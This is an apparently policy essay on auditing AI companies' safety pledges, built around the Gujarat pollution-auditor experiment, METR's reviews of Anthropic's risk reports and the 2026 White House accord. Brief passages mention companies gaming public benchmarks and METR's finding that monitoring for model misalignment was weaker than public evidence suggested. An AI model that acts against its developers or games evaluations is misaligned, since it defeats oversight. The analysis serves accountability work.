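A surprise re-check makes false claims riskier. Suppose a company has earned points for 30 claims, six of them exaggerated. If a checker picks five at random and asks for dated proof within two days, she has a 70% chance of picking at least one exaggerated claim. If only two are exaggerated, the chance is 31%. The company doesn't know which five she will pick, so it has to be ready to prove all 30.

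The evidence a checker examines matters as much as the surprise. Before paying rewards for vaccination, Gavi sent auditors to compare clinics' records with the national totals. A clinic that invented its figures could pass if everyone above it copied them correctly. In an AI company, the checker should ask for the access logs of a red-teaming exercise, not the report describing it. The work might take two people a week at each company, which is affordable. Getting permission is harder, because a signatory can refuse. Negotiators would have to include the right to check in the pledge before anyone signs. Checkers can misreport too, especially if the company pays them.

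A second measure that the company doesn't control is the strongest defence against paperwork that makes its conduct look better than it is. Household surveys exposed the inflated vaccine figures because they didn't rely on the clinics' counts. The nearest equivalent in AI is to buy ordinary access to a released model and try to get harmful answers from it with questions that nobody has published. The questions need to be unpublished because a company can train a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it safer.

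Using a second measure is the most expensive defence. A national household survey usually costs more than a million dollars, and surveys can be years apart. Testing a chatbot is cheaper, but testers must write new questions each time because a company may learn the old ones. Some conduct, such as the protection of model weights, cannot be measured from outside the company. The second measure also works best while nobody is paid or praised for improving it, as was the case with measles vaccination in Sandefur and Glassman's study. Once it appears on a scorecard, companies have a reason to game it too.

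Rotating the indicators makes it harder for companies to prepare for them. Suppose a scorer keeps a bank of 60 questions and draws 20 at random each year. A company that has polished its documents on 20 of the 60 can expect only about seven of them to come up, whereas all 20 could count if the list were fixed.

Rotating the questions makes scores noisier. If a company's conduct satisfies half of the 60 questions, the choice of questions alone could easily move its score by nine percentage points from one year to the next, which is more than many real improvements would. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition, which makes its results easier to compare over time but also makes the assessment easier for companies to prepare for. Keeping them is probably the better choice with only nine companies to score. A scorer who does rotate questions should keep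 a fixed core and report the results on it separately.

A company can also raise its score by changing the promise itself. To detect this, an evaluator needs to save a dated copy of each version and score the company's conduct against both the version it signed up to and the current one. She can also check every version against the same questions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* supplies questions she can use, including whether the company says when it would halt a release and when it would halt development.

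Companies will soon do some of the archiving themselves. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish and justify significant changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and signatories of the EU code have to add a list of changes to each new version. Anthropic has promised to keep its past roadmaps online. Most of the work is in the scoring, because new versions appear often. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 by 8 July. The institute collected its evidence until early June and graded version 3.2. An evaluator could limit the work by scoring whichever versions are in force on two fixed dates a year.

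The larger drawback of archiving is that it discourages companies from making specific promises. If evaluators always hold a company to its most ambitious text, its lawyers will advise it to write something vaguer next time, and vague promises are almost impossible to score. A pledge could reduce this risk by letting signatories weaken a promise if they give, say, six months' public notice and explain why. Evaluators would score them against the old text until the notice period ended.

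## Who audits, and who pays the auditor

A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

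### Auditors whom the factories paid

Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Under the usual system, a plant chose an audit firm and paid it. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers before the study that audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so an honest auditor would have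 lost money.

To measure how unreliable, the researchers hired engineering colleges to repeat the readings at the same places, without warning the plants. The table shows the results for suspended particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust, at plants under the usual system:

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

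The auditors must have invented many of their figures, because the re-checks did not find the same cluster of readings just under the limit. If plants had been spending just enough on filters to stay legal, the cluster would have appeared in both the audits and the re-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

### Four reforms in one package

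The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 kept the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- The colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
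- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the reform, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at once reported more violations at their reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the reformed auditors' dust readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

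The reformed plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, where the standard deviation was 203. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

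Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four reforms, because every reformed plant got all four. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher fees alone probably wouldn't have been enough, because taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them, and the reform raised the average fee by only 21,000. The reforms also depend on each other. With re-checks but no lottery, for example, a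 plant could still look for an auditor with a lenient reputation.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The 2023 White House commitments called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology, PBS reported. The 2026 accord goes further. Officials and signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

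The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. An evaluator should score a company whose committee meets in March differently from one with no auditor on 1 January, because the companies promised to have an auditor by then but only aimed to hold the meeting on time.

The hiring date is firm, but much else about the audits is not:

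- **Choice of auditor.** Each company hires its own.
- **Access.** The accord contains broad requirements for the outside assessment, according to Duball. None of the December dates concerns what an auditor may see.
- **Publication.** None of the dates concerns this either, so there is no day by which the public can expect to read a finding.
- **Completion.** Stan reports that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

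A company could keep its promise by hiring a small consultancy on New Year's Eve to read one document a year.

The timing is also awkward, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the deadline for their internal standards, which they write themselves. In Gujarat the government set the dust limit, and the auditor only had to compare a reading with it. An AI auditor could usefully advise its client on what the standards should be, but would then be checking its own advice.

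### What METR saw at Anthropic

Some developers already let outsiders examine their safety claims. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its own models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the passages it planned to remove, so the reviewers could compare the public version with the full text.

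Such exchanges can change the document under review. METR (2026) examined the February version of a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and received a revised version on 3 March. It reviewed the two versions separately and described how its reviews differed. This is good practice because it lets readers see what changed. Otherwise, a company's report might look sound only because the reviewer had helped to repair it.

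METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic's next report was 186 pages and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess, in a review of the misalignment section published on 20 October 2026, was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

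METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for giving auditors more information than the public gets.

METR's role is closer to that of the engineering colleges in Gujarat than to that of the auditors, because Anthropic writes the report on itself and METR checks it. But the colleges turned up unannounced and took their own samples, while METR works by agreement and largely from material that Anthropic provides. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on the companies, since they can decline to invite a reviewer back. Anthropic let METR return after the critical review in May, which is encouraging, but that was one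 company's choice, and it could choose differently next year.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

METR judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported a claim about risk. An ethics-based audit checks whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with moral principles or norms, so it is a closer match for most voluntary AI guidelines than METR's review. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent such an audit of its use of AI, which they describe in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022).

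They found that the main difficulties were familiar management problems and had little to do with measuring algorithms. A large, decentralised company had to apply the same standards throughout, decide what the audit covered, persuade staff to change how they worked, and measure actual outcomes.

An auditor's independence depends partly on who decides what the audit covers. A drug company may use statistical software in hundreds of places, and if it decides which of them count as AI, it also decides what the auditor examines. In Gujarat, the regulator had already decided which plants and pollutants an audit covered. The issuer of a voluntary guideline could reduce the problem by asking companies for a full list of their systems and letting the auditor choose which to examine.

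The table compares these arrangements with the four Gujarat reforms:

| | Lottery assigns the auditor | Central fund pays | Surprise re-checks | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | No, the plant chose | No, the plant paid | No | No |
| Gujarat, reformed | Yes | Yes | A fifth of readings | From the second year |
| White House accord | No, each company hires its own | No | None announced | None announced |
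| METR's reviews of Anthropic | No, by agreement with the company | No, but METR takes no fee | No | No |
| AstraZeneca's ethics audit | No, the company arranged it | No | No, though researchers observed the company | No |

None of the AI arrangements has adopted any of the four reforms, although METR's refusal of fees achieves part of what a central fund would. The accord's auditors may still report honestly, since an auditor with a reputation to protect may behave better than an underpaid firm in Ahmedabad. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better where a few large firms dominate auditing, but they point out that even there it has not reliably kept reports honest in recent American history.

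### Reasons for letting companies choose

Companies have three serious reasons for wanting to choose their auditors, and the weakest is secrecy. Developers don't want rivals to learn how they train their models, and they have good reason not to publish their security weaknesses. This is a reason to limit what an auditor publishes, but not to let the company choose the auditor, since one picked by lottery could sign the same confidentiality agreement.

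An auditor can also tell the public whether the information a company withholds matters to the audit's conclusions. In a pilot, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but trusting an outsider is better than trusting the company.

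Security is a better reason to restrict auditors' access, because each outsider with deep access to a model is another person thieves could bribe or hack. Yet Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" to verify safety commitments. OpenAI backs a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. A company could keep the right to reject a particular person on security grounds if it had to give reasons and couldn't pick the replacement.

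The strongest reason against assigning auditors by lottery is that expertise is scarce. After the September meeting President Trump said that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the study's first year. Far fewer organisations could audit the training of an advanced model, and some of those already work with the companies. A lottery among three auditors, two of which already advise the company, would achieve little. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits.

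The other reforms don't need a large pool of auditors. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, which would pay auditors the same fee whether their reports were flattering or unwelcome. The White House is a poor candidate to run the fund, because it wants its accord to look successful.

One capable body that doesn't compete for audits, such as a university or a government testing institute, is enough to re-check auditors' work. It would have to repeat individual tests instead of whole reports. If an auditor files one report a year and the checker repeats a fifth of all reports, a false report has an 80% chance of going undetected. If the report rests on 50 separate tests, ten of them with false results, and the checker repeats each test with a probability of one in five, all ten false results go undetected only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

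Paying auditors for accuracy would be hardest to copy. Two laboratories that measure dust in the same chimney should get similar results, but two honest teams can disagree about how dangerous a model is. A bonus for agreeing with the checker could therefore teach auditors to guess the checker's opinion. It would be safer to tie bonuses to facts with one right answer, such as how many releases went through a review or whether the access logs match the company's account.

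Even an honest audit may change little if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the study, whereas the accord carries no penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed include ways to tell outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the faults. Gujarat's accurate reporting might therefore be easier to reproduce in AI than its fall in pollution.

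### What an honest audit still can't show

An auditor who visits a company and reports truthfully can establish whether it followed the guidelines that day, but not whether the guidelines changed its behaviour, because the visit gives no estimate of what the company would have done without them.

The Gujarat figures show that an audit can measure adherence accurately without measuring how much a reform changed it. In the final survey, about 60% of readings at the reformed plants were within the legal limits, and an auditor who saw only those plants could accurately report 60% adherence. But 57% of readings at the other plants were also legal, a difference of about three percentage points that could be chance. The researchers knew this only because they had a comparison group. They also found the larger improvement only because they recorded how much each plant polluted, since a very dirty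 plant can halve its pollution and still be over the limit.

Better auditing can make conduct seem to get worse. In the audit reports, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.10 standard deviations higher than at the others, although it was actually lower. The reform had made the auditors more truthful, but somebody who read only the reports would have concluded that it had made the plants dirtier. If the accord's auditors do their work well, their first reports may likewise describe more failures than the companies' own documents did. An evaluator who concluded from this difference that safety got worse after the accord would be making the same mistake.

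An evaluator should also compare the promise to hire an auditor with what the companies would have done without the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all taken part in METR's pilot months before they signed the accord. If they report in January that an outsider now examines their safety work, the evaluator should ask what this auditor can see or do that METR couldn't, and what the companies had already planned for 2027. She would also need to check whether Nvidia and SpaceX had earlier outside reviews before crediting the accord with their first.

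The auditors could collect much of this evidence themselves by recording when each control they examine was introduced and checking whether plans from before September 2026 already included it. They are better placed to do this than any later evaluator because they will be inside the companies while the files are recent.
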